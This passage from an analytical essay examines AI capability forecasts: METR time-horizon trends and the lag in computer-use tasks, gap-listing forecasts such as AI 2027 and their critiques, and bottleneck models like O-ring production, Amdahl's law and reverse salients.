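The self-driving figure counts an hour of driving without a human taking over as success at an hour-long task. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but could not get the data it needed, so the slow rate may reflect Tesla more than driving in general. METR found no useful time horizon for questions about videos, because longer videos were barely harder for the models.

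METR suggested that poor tooling might explain part of the gap in computer use. OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of sampled failures, often after the agent had planned the right steps. But horizons were also about 50 times shorter on WebArena, a set of website tasks where agents read the page's underlying structure without having to interpret an image. Clicking errors can't easily explain the whole gap.

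In a later note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gives poor perception as one cause. Poor perception is a weakness in the model rather than its tools, even if it shows up as a misplaced click. This affects the forecast because a developer can fix a faulty mouse tool in one release, while better perception usually takes training.

### How long a fifty-fold gap lasts

To grow 50-fold, a horizon has to double 5.6 times, since log₂ 50 is 5.6. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the lag:

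| Trend | Doubling time | Time to grow 50-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Software since 2024, as METR estimated in January 2026 | 89 days | 16.5 months |
| Software in METR's cross-domain study | About 4 months | 23 months |
| Software since 2019 | 196 days | 3 years |
| Tesla self-driving | 20 months | 9.4 years |

The 23-month figure agrees with METR's remark that computer use was about two years behind.

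These lags measure how long the weaker ability will take to reach the stronger one's present level. Suppose the software horizon is 100 minutes, the computer-use horizon is 2 minutes, and both double every four months. Computer use reaches 100 minutes after about 23 months, but by then software has reached about 5,000 minutes. The software horizon is still 50 times as long, and it will remain so as long as both grow at the same rate.

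Computer use can catch up with software only if its horizon grows faster. If its horizon doubled every three months while software's doubled every four, computer use would gain one doubling a year and catch up after 5.6 years.

For most purposes, though, the weaker ability only needs to reach the human standard, not match AI's stronger abilities. For AI to complete half of all eight-hour computer tasks, the 2-minute horizon would have to grow 240-fold, which would take 32 months at a four-month doubling time. Reaching an 80% success rate would take another nine months.

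### Checking the forecast against 2026

METR estimated that AI's time horizon for computer use in March 2025 was about 2 minutes, 50 times shorter than for software. A projection of that horizon to March 2026 can be compared with GPT-5.4's score of 75.0% on OSWorld that month.

METR divides human times by the human success rate, to allow for people who fail, which raises the median OSWorld task from 112 seconds to 155. With a slope of 0.6, the predictions are:

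| Doubling time | Horizon in March 2026 | Success on a 112-second task | Success on a 155-second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 34 minutes | 93% | 90% |
| 4 months | 16 minutes | 87% | 83% |
| 196 days | 7 minutes | 76% | 71% |

The slowest trend gave the closest prediction. By this calculation, a score of 75% corresponds to a horizon of 7 to 9 minutes, so the horizon doubled every five and a half to seven months. A model working alone reached 86% in August, about five months later than the trend of doubling every four months predicted.

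The calculation treats every task as if it had the median length. If half the tasks took a quarter of that time and half took four times as long, the 87% prediction would fall to 81%. The starting horizon is also uncertain, and a horizon of 1 minute would give 78%. If agents could pass none of the roughly 10% of tasks with serious errors, a score of 75% overall would mean they passed 83% of the sound ones. Each of these adjustments narrows the gap between the four-month trend's prediction and the actual result, so the check doesn't rule that trend out. The trend's slope also comes from software tasks and may be wrong for computer use.

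OSWorld 2.0 is a second check, with much longer tasks that have a median length of 1.6 hours. For June 2026, the four-month trend predicts 25% completion and the 196-day trend predicts 12%. The best system completed 20.6%, which corresponds to a horizon of about 20 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The grading was stricter than in the first test, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

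The two checks put the computer-use horizon at roughly 7 to 20 minutes in the first half of 2026. METR's estimate of the software horizon at that time was about 12 hours (for Claude Opus 4.6), or 36 to 108 times as long. Computer use had improved several-fold without clearly catching up. If the computer-use horizon keeps growing at the rates in these checks, it will reach software's March 2025 level between about spring 2027 and mid-2028.

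### Which doubling time to use

METR's 2026 estimates of how fast AI models' time horizons double depend heavily on the starting year. With its January task suite, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks also matters. With the older suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The January suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made progress look faster.

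In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some of them by up to 20%. The mistake had also tended to shorten weak models' horizons, so the 89-day estimate, which predates the correction, is probably a little too fast.

The longest horizons are also the hardest to measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

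The fitting method can lower a model's horizon even when its performance improves. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because perfect results on short tasks made the curve steeper.

If the leader's true horizon is half the estimate, the lag shrinks by only one doubling, or about four months. But using a doubling time of 196 days instead of 89 more than doubles the lag.

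METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that leading systems, including GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 50-fold increase takes about 20 months.

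The rate could still rise or fall. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of compute spending. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of help from AI.

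Past data don't show whether a steady or an accelerating trend is more likely. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's results about equally well. A steady trend reaches a time horizon of 125 years between 2031 and 2033, while an accelerating one reaches it between 2028 and 2032. The choice of curve matters less for forecasts one or two years ahead.

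### Too few lagging domains

Computer use is the only domain with very short horizons in METR's comparison, so METR acknowledges that it doesn't know whether such domains generally catch up or stagnate. It also notes that the benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

The domains with measured trends may also improve faster than others, since progress tends to be fast where there are public tests with automatic grading. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes, but one measurement isn't enough to calculate a growth rate. A forecaster who expects physical skills to improve as slowly as Tesla's self-driving will predict a lag five times as long as one who expects them to improve as fast as software skills.

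### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR originally estimated Opus 4.5 could handle tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%.

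METR agrees that some work needs a success rate of at least 98% before it is worth automating. With a slope of 0.6, going from 50% to 98% on tasks of the same length takes 6.5 doublings, more than closing the 50-fold gap would take. At four months per doubling, that is 26 months. The true figure could be very different, because models sometimes fail trivial tasks in ways the curve doesn't predict. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

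An average success rate of 50% also combines different kinds of failure. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Letting it try again and checking the answers could help on the tasks with mixed results. The tasks it always failed probably need a better model or a tool it lacks.

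### Clean tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too unrealistic to show how close AI is to replacing workers. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people or agents, and few impose tight resource limits or punish mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems perform worse on messier tasks, but that scores on these tasks improved at a similar rate to scores on less messy ones.

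Experience with the code also matters. When METR tested people on problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR's time horizons resemble the contractors' times, so matching the staff would take another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or nine to 17 months if horizons double every four months.

Companies have begun to publish results from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates AI's 80% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he gets about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

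Yet OpenAI's results on longer tasks improved quickly. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

These results may be compatible with Naam's. A logistic curve through each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon that grows from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, and an 80% horizon that grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. This reconstruction is rough because each curve has just two points and there is no data below two hours. But it suggests that agents can become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones, so the measured growth rate depends on the success rate one requires.

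Judgement is harder still to plot as a trend. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When every attempt at a task fails, there is no growth rate to extrapolate. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

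### Tools and models in one trend

Marcus also points out that METR's graph doesn't show what caused the improvement. He suspects that much of the recent progress came from code interpreters, checkers and harnesses. Kwa and colleagues list better tool use among the main causes, along with improved reliability, reasoning and ability to adapt to mistakes.

Their sample of failed attempts suggests the models themselves became better at using tools. GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1, a later OpenAI model, did so in two of 32. Changing the harness has also made little difference in METR's tests. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of at most eight percentage points when they ran the same model in three harnesses, although tokens per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40.

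But such comparisons can't show how much of the trend comes from having a code interpreter at all, because every harness compared lets the model run code. The lag calculation can therefore estimate when a whole system will reach a given level if tools keep improving at their usual pace, but not how much sooner it would get there if developers built tools faster.

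## What do forecasts that list the remaining gaps say?

Forecasters can extend a trend only where someone has measured one. For abilities without a measured trend, such as designing a useful test of AI, some forecasters list the gaps between today's AI and a chosen end point. They judge what kind of advance would close each gap, estimate how long that will take, and combine the estimates into a date.

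Adding the middle estimates for each gap doesn't always give the middle estimate for the total. Suppose an AI lacks two abilities, each equally likely to take 1, 6 or 36 months to develop, and developers have to finish one before starting the other. The middle estimate for each is 6 months, and these add up to 12. If the two times are unrelated, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 7, 7, 12, 37, 37, 42, 42 and 72 months, and the middle one is 37. If the two abilities always take equally long, perhaps because both depend on general progress, the possible totals are 2, 12 and 72 months, and the middle one is 12. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how the gaps are related, as well as how long each will take to close.

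### From chatbot to remote worker

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote one of the best-known lists of remaining gaps. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that models have abilities they can't use because something simple holds them back. A person who had to answer every mathematics problem with the first thing that came to mind would have the same trouble. He calls removing such limits "unhobbling".

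Aschenbrenner uses the term for web browsers, code execution and harnesses, but also for training on human feedback, which turned raw text predictors into usable chatbots. He cites METR's tests of systems built on the same GPT-4 base model. The base model completed 5% of the tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and later training, tools and a better harness raised this to nearly 40%.

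He named five limits that remained in 2024. Their present standing, going by the evidence in earlier sections, is mixed:

| What models lacked in 2024 | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Thinking before they answer | Leading models now do this routinely |
| Using a computer | Above the 2024 human score on short tasks, but at most about 44% of long tasks fully completed |
| Working alone for days | Leading systems reportedly complete about half of tasks that take a person a week |
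| Long-term memory | Notes and records help, but the weights stay fixed |
| Knowledge of the user and the company | Integrations supply documents, but not unwritten practice |

Aschenbrenner thought three advances would be enough. One was a context window long enough for a model to read a company's documents and messages, as a new employee would. Another was the ability to use a computer the way people do.

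The third was longer thinking. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a few hundred tokens equal a few minutes of thought and several million equal months. Models in 2024 could use only hundreds productively, which left room for roughly a 10,000-fold increase. In experiments with the board game Hex, about 16 times as much computation during play could replace ten times as much in training. Aschenbrenner estimated that if language models worked the same way, the extra thinking would be worth roughly a 1,000-fold increase in training compute.

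He didn't estimate when each limit would be removed. He expected small advances to remove them while the underlying models also improved, leading by 2027 to a drop-in remote worker that a company could give a project and leave alone for weeks. Toner's exchange about adoption refers to the same kind of system.

With about a year left, the forecast has been most accurate where developers could train the model, as with reasoning and screen control. Progress has been slower on memory and company knowledge, which a new employee acquires in the first months of a job. The 2026 memory experiments give some support to Aschenbrenner's idea of relying on a long context, because using the full history often worked better than more elaborate systems. But an agent that leaves more than half of its long computer tasks unfinished still needs a supervisor.

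### Seven gaps on the way to a superhuman coder

In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, an AI company develops a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) give the calculations behind this date in a supplement, *Timelines Forecast*. They define a superhuman coder as an AI agent that completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and is efficient enough for the company to run 30 of them for every research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

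The supplement contains two models. The simpler one extends METR's time horizons. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", is the one Lifland trusts more. It starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, by scoring about as well as the best human could in eight hours per task. It then adds the time needed to get from RE-Bench to real work at an AI company. Lifland, Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch each estimated seven gaps. These are their medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

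| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
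| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecast in the first row comes closest to a calculation. In Lifland's middle estimates, an AI that has mastered RE-Bench will have an 80% time horizon of about 2.7 hours, and the first milestone requires a horizon of about 89 hours. Going from 2.7 to 89 hours takes five doublings. At three months per doubling, closing the gap would take 15 months. Lifland's simulation, which also allows for changes in the doubling time, gives 18 months.

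The other rows depend much more on judgement. For work without tests or clear instructions, Lifland first guessed that AI would be set back by 1 to 18 months if it lost a familiar technique, making many attempts and having a scoring program pick the best. He then raised the range because vague projects are much harder than working without that technique, and lowered it because an AI that can handle month-long projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. He had OpenAI's o3-mini model combine the ranges, and kept its result of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right.

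Lifland assumes such a range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, and uses a lognormal distribution, which allows for very long delays. The distribution's median is the geometric mean of the range's two ends, here √(0.8 × 45) = 6 months.

A computer then simulates thousands of possible futures. Each run goes roughly like this:

1. Draw a date for the mastery of RE-Bench from the forecaster's range.
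2. Draw a time for each gap. The draws have a correlation of 0.7, so a run in which one gap takes unusually long tends to have other slow gaps too.
3. Add the times.
4. Shorten the total to allow for AI's help with AI research. At twice the 2024 pace, for example, a 6-month gap takes 3 months.
5. Subtract about a month, because companies have better models internally than the ones they have released.

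Lifland's median date was December 2028, Jurkovic's was in 2027 and FutureSearch's was in 2032. All three thought 2027 was one of the most likely single years, but Lifland and FutureSearch thought a later date was more likely than not. Lifland's 80% range ran from December 2025 to after 2050. When the forecasters allowed for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics and the economy, their medians moved to 2030, 2028 and 2033.

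The three forecasters used the same end point and the same list of gaps, so their five-year spread comes entirely from judgement. FutureSearch's estimates for the gaps add up to 42 months more than Jurkovic's, and 15 of those months come from work without tests or clear instructions. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch points out that a team of agents has a lot to decide even on a single well-defined project, including which approach to try first and how to divide the work. METR's November 2026 finding that none of the models' test designs were useful suggests that FutureSearch was right to expect a large gap for this kind of work.

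### What the critics found

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a forum user called titotal. The supplement shows a curve, fitted to past RE-Bench scores, that reaches mastery in 2026. titotal read the code and found that it never uses the curve. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates instead. titotal at first called this a falsehood, but withdrew the word because the supplement does list the ranges in a table.

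The curve also depends on a guess about the highest possible score, which Lifland and Jurkovic put at about 2.0. Mastery means a score of 1.5, so the curve would never reach it if the ceiling were 1.4. titotal also calculated that Lifland's median would be four years later without the assumption that AI speeds up its own development. titotal objected that nobody can check the gaps because they are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

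Lifland and his colleagues accepted that they should have explained the role of judgement more clearly, and that the model might not need the RE-Bench step. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But in a longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they defend using uncertain models. They argue that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AGI will arrive, and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a good reason to build such a model, but it doesn't make the inputs more reliable.

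The reply also shows how much the corrections changed the forecast, but only for the simpler time-horizon model. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland's own revision of the benchmarks-and-gaps model in May 2025 had moved its median from December 2028 to March 2030.

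*Comments on AI 2027*, a forum post, argues that people are bad at judging what a job requires, so whatever gaps they list, they tend to discover more once AI has closed those. A reply to the post argues that earlier benchmarks were more clearly unlike real work, but concedes that the warning is fair. In a recent example, OSWorld's longer tasks revealed weaknesses that its two-minute tasks had not.

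The table's seventh row is meant to cover such surprises. It makes up 9% of Jurkovic's total, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's. If half of the gaps in a real job become visible only later, all three allowances are far too small.

### The model that replaced it

The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will fully automate coding about three to five years later than the earlier models predicted. A large part of the delay comes from expecting less help from AI before that point, the same assumption that made a four-year difference in titotal's test.

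The new model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how far AI is from an "automated coder", a milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August, the project reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again.

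The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also compares the original *AI 2027* scenario with events and finds that AI has progressed about 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted a superhuman coder 23 months after its publication. At 70% to 90% of that pace, the coder would take 26 to 33 months and arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. This conversion is rough because progress so far may be a poor guide to the hardest part.

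The update adds a simpler method that doesn't need a list of gaps. It assumes that the extra coding speed AI provides grows exponentially. Suppose AI lets engineers code 1.5 times as fast, so the extra is 0.5. If the extra doubles every six months, it reaches 4 after 18 months, and they code five times as fast. The measured speed-up already reflects every gap that slows the engineers down, including gaps nobody has named. But the speed-up is hard to measure, and developers can't use it to choose which gap to work on.

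### One breakthrough from a perfect score

Khoja and Hiscott published their forecast in October 2025, using the ten abilities on which GPT-5 scored 57%. For each ability with points missing, they ask which of three kinds of advance it needs:

- ordinary research and engineering
- a "standard breakthrough", about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024
- a "paradigm shift", on the scale of large language models themselves

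These forecasts say that ordinary engineering can close nearly all the remaining gaps, though the evidence varies from gap to gap. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025. At that rate, models would reach the human average of 88.9% about ten months later. On one test of mistaken recall, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to more than 30% of questions, but Anthropic's models already did much better. The forecasts also suggest that companies have neglected hearing, since a small startup's voice models were ahead of those from the largest developers.

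Khoja and Hiscott's case is weakest for understanding how physical objects behave. The best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, which tests whether they can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott say they wouldn't be surprised if general progress led to large improvements, but they have no trend to support this.

They think only long-term memory storage, or continual learning, needs a breakthrough. Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later, undated note on the article, Khoja writes that newer models have made him more confident in these figures, but he doesn't give those models' scores.

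The forecast depends heavily on memory. To pass 95%, a model with full marks on everything else would still need more than half of the points for memory storage.

Khoja's two probabilities also suggest that he expects the monthly chance of a breakthrough to rise over time. If that chance were constant, a 50% probability by the end of 2028 would imply about 68% by the end of 2030, but he gives 80%. The chance might rise if more researchers work on memory and ordinary engineering removes the other gaps in the meantime.

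In *At the threshold*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre lists abilities in which AI fell short of human experts in 2024 and estimates how it will reach human level in each. For learning and memory, he gives 5% to scaling up existing methods, 80% to adding other known techniques and 15% to new ones. In nearly every row of his table, the three figures add up to 100%, which leaves no chance that AI never reaches human level. His percentages don't include dates, so they can't be used to confirm or contradict Khoja's forecast. However, Aguirre is more optimistic than Khoja about known techniques for memory, some of which belong to the harness and not the model.

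### A decade, or a quarter of a century

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what would take so long, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work," according to a transcript excerpt on Longterm Wiki (2025). He was talking about coding agents, the first step in the *AI 2027* scenario. His estimate is a judgement of how long it will take to supply all the abilities that agents still lack, without a separate time for each.

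Reliability may explain part of the difference. The same rough calculation that put 98% success about 26 months behind 50% puts 99.9% just under four years behind it. Someone could therefore accept the measured trend and still expect a useful agent to take much longer than an impressive demonstration.

Karpathy's date of about 2035 can't be checked yet. Agents have improved a great deal since he gave it, but his forecast was about whether they work dependably. Judging by Naam's figures, reliability on short tasks seems to have improved more slowly than success on long ones.

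The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives an even later date for AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median year of 2050 for AI experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability for that is 80%, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), though medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

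The panel's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in one occupation would be enough to delay the date. An AI could get full marks on all ten of Hendrycks's abilities and still fail because it doesn't know whom to ask for an exception at Georgetown. The institute has noted that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress, so 2050 may be too late even by this definition.

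### Why the dates are so far apart

| Forecast | End point | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Drop-in remote worker | By 2027 |
| Lifland, benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | Superhuman coder | 50% by March 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Khoja, October 2025 | More than 95% on the ten abilities | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI, loosely defined | About 2035 |
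| Expert panel, 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

The dates differ partly because the forecasts predict different milestones. An automated coder only has to master one kind of work, with plenty of training data and automatic tests, so it could easily arrive years before an AI that meets the panel's standard. Forecasts of 2028 for the coder and 2050 for every office job could therefore both be right.

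But different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, since Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch differed by five years when using the same one. A median also leaves out how uncertain the forecaster is. Lifland is known for early dates, yet his original 80% range for the superhuman coder extended past 2050.

Forecasters also disagree about whether a workaround closes a gap. Aschenbrenner would use a very long context to teach a new AI worker about the company. Khoja and Hiscott think this method disguises the lack of memory. If an agent in 2028 does a year's work with the help of excellent notes, Aschenbrenner could call the gap closed, while the model might still score low on memory in Khoja's test.

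This disagreement matters most for continual learning. *Continual Learning*, a blog essay, argues that nobody can give a confident date for AGI, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, leaving no trend to extend. It also distinguishes storing information from learning. A household robot needs storage to recall which plants it watered last week, but must learn from experience to get better at looking after them.

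The essay is right that two scores of zero can't support an extrapolation, and Khoja's dates for memory are a judgement. But those scores are for models alone, while the 2026 memory experiments measured how much whole systems gain from experience. If researchers repeat those experiments on later systems, they will have a trend for memory with tools, even if the model alone still scores zero.

None of these forecasts estimates how long tools alone would take to close the gaps. Khoja's is mainly about models, since it requires a high score for memory, which he doubts tools can supply. Aschenbrenner combines tools with new training. Lifland and Jurkovic allow any tool or harness that costs no more than a human doing the same task, so their dates are for whole systems. Karpathy and the expert panel consider what AI can do, however developers achieve it. A better harness or a new integration could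 bring most of these dates forward, but it would have little effect on Khoja's unless it gave the model something his test counts as memory.

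## Does the last open gap set the pace?

Forecasts that list AI's remaining gaps usually date their milestone to when the last gap closes. This rests on an argument about bottlenecks. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick writes that "a system is only as functional as its worst components", so even a little unevenness can stop a very capable AI from automating a job. If so, average progress is a poor guide to automation, and one persistent weakness could delay it for years. The strength of this argument depends on how the parts of a job fit together.

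### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time, and mistakes in different steps are unrelated, it completes 0.99²⁰ = 82% of jobs. At 95% per step, it completes 36%.

*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) uses the same multiplication to model uneven abilities. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a job has 20 steps, an AI that is 99% reliable at 19 of them and 50% reliable at the last completes 41% of jobs. Making the 19 strong steps perfect would raise that only to 50%, while bringing the weak step up to 99% would double it to 82%.

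This calculation assumes that nobody notices a failed step. If the AI detects every failure and can retry each failed step once, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the AI completes 95% of jobs instead of 36%. If it detects only half of its failures, it completes 59%. Agents did little to recover from mistakes on the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, so the lower completion rates are probably more accurate for them.

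For other work, Coey points out that one success can be enough if the result is easy to check, as with a mathematical proof. An AI's best performance then matters more than its worst. For example, an AI that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, if the attempts are independent.

### Nine-tenths of a job

The bottleneck argument gives a milder result when someone else can do the part that AI can't. Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours and AI does 90 hours' worth of it ten times faster. The job now takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours, so it is 5.3 times faster overall. If p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it does that share, then:

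overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Computer designers call this formula Amdahl's law. It also shows that further speedups help less and less. If AI does its share 100 times faster instead of ten, the job takes 10.9 hours. At 1,000 times faster, it takes 10.1 hours. However fast the AI gets, the whole job can never be more than ten times faster, because the person still needs 10 hours.

An open gap therefore has little effect on the pace at first, but a larger one as everything else speeds up, until it becomes the main limit. In this example, the person's tenth of the work takes up 53% of the total time once AI does the rest ten times faster. Mollick describes the same shift in drug development, where finding promising drugs faster soon leaves trials and approval as the limit.

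### Do gaps close together?

For the third calculation, suppose five gaps each have a 50% chance of closing by the end of 2028. If their closing dates are independent, the chance that all five close by then is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the gaps always close together, it is 50%. The middle rows below assume the closing dates follow bell curves with the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between closing dates | Chance that all five gaps close |
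|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |

*AI 2027* assumes a correlation of 0.7 between its seven gaps. The best available evidence comes from comparing test scores across many models, and it shows that models that do well on one test usually do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on twelve tests, which found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single underlying factor explains 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models.

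There are exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variation across five benchmarks, but also that scores on a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The paper accepts pairs of tests with as few as five models in common, so the low correlation may be a fluke. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found a lower average correlation, 0.56, and separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

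The 0.73 correlation should not go straight into the table, because it is between scores rather than closing dates. Ilić and Gignac's general factor has a correlation of about 0.6 with model size, so it partly reflects bigger models doing better at nearly everything. Two abilities can also improve together and still reach human level years apart, as the time horizons for software and computer use suggest.

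These studies also leave out some of the most important gaps. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. A test on which every model scores zero can't correlate with other tests, so researchers can't use it to judge whether memory will improve along with other abilities.

Gaps that close through more computing power and better general training probably close together. A gap that needs a new method, a permission or a machine is less likely to close with them. If four of the five gaps always closed together and the fifth was unrelated, the fifth would halve the chance of closing all five, from 50% to 25%. Memory is in roughly that position in Khoja and Hiscott's forecast.

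### Reverse salients

Mollick argues that bottlenecks need not last, because developers concentrate on whatever holds their systems back, as they did with mathematics once it became an obvious barrier. He calls such a weakness a "reverse salient", a term for a stretch of a battle line that has fallen behind the rest.

Mollick's main example is the slides that Google's Nano Banana Pro can draw. For more than a year, models had been able to decide what belonged on each slide, and better images suddenly made that ability more useful. He expects more jumps like this, with little warning, and recommends watching bottlenecks rather than benchmarks.

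The term comes from the history of technology. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) describes the case that led him to the idea. From the mid-nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, and the resulting magnetic fields disturbed the ship's compass. As guns gained range, errors in direction mattered more. An arms race brought money for research, and by the eve of the First World War Elmer Sperry and other inventors had introduced the gyrocompass, which relies on the earth's rotation instead of its magnetism.

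The compass had worked well enough on wooden ships and became a problem only because other parts of the ship improved. Hughes argues that this is typical, since changing one part of a system often upsets another. According to the blog Rough Type, reverse salients also tend to form repeatedly in the same places, so a problem engineers once solved can come back. Computer use followed a similar pattern when researchers moved from two-minute tasks to longer ones.

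Not every weakness attracts a Sperry. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, draws four conditions for a reverse salient from Hughes's writings:

- The system around it is expanding.
- People who could fix the problem can see it.
- The system can't reach an important goal without a fix.
- The problem is specific to that system.

Memory clearly meets the first two conditions, and the argument over notes and long contexts is about whether it meets the third. The unwritten habits of one university's finance office don't meet the second, because no AI developer is likely to know about them.

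Shields also disputes Hughes's claim that removing a reverse salient adds to a system's momentum. The system may already have lost its lead during the delay, or the solution may give rise to a competing system. Dedehayir and Mäkinen (2008), in *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap*, recount the best-known example. Thomas Edison's direct-current network could not carry low-voltage electricity far at a reasonable cost. He tried a three-wire design, different arrangements of generators, and storage batteries. These all helped, but none solved the problem. The solution was alternating current, which required a different system. If lasting memory needs a new kind of model, much of the software built around today's models could become obsolete in the same way.

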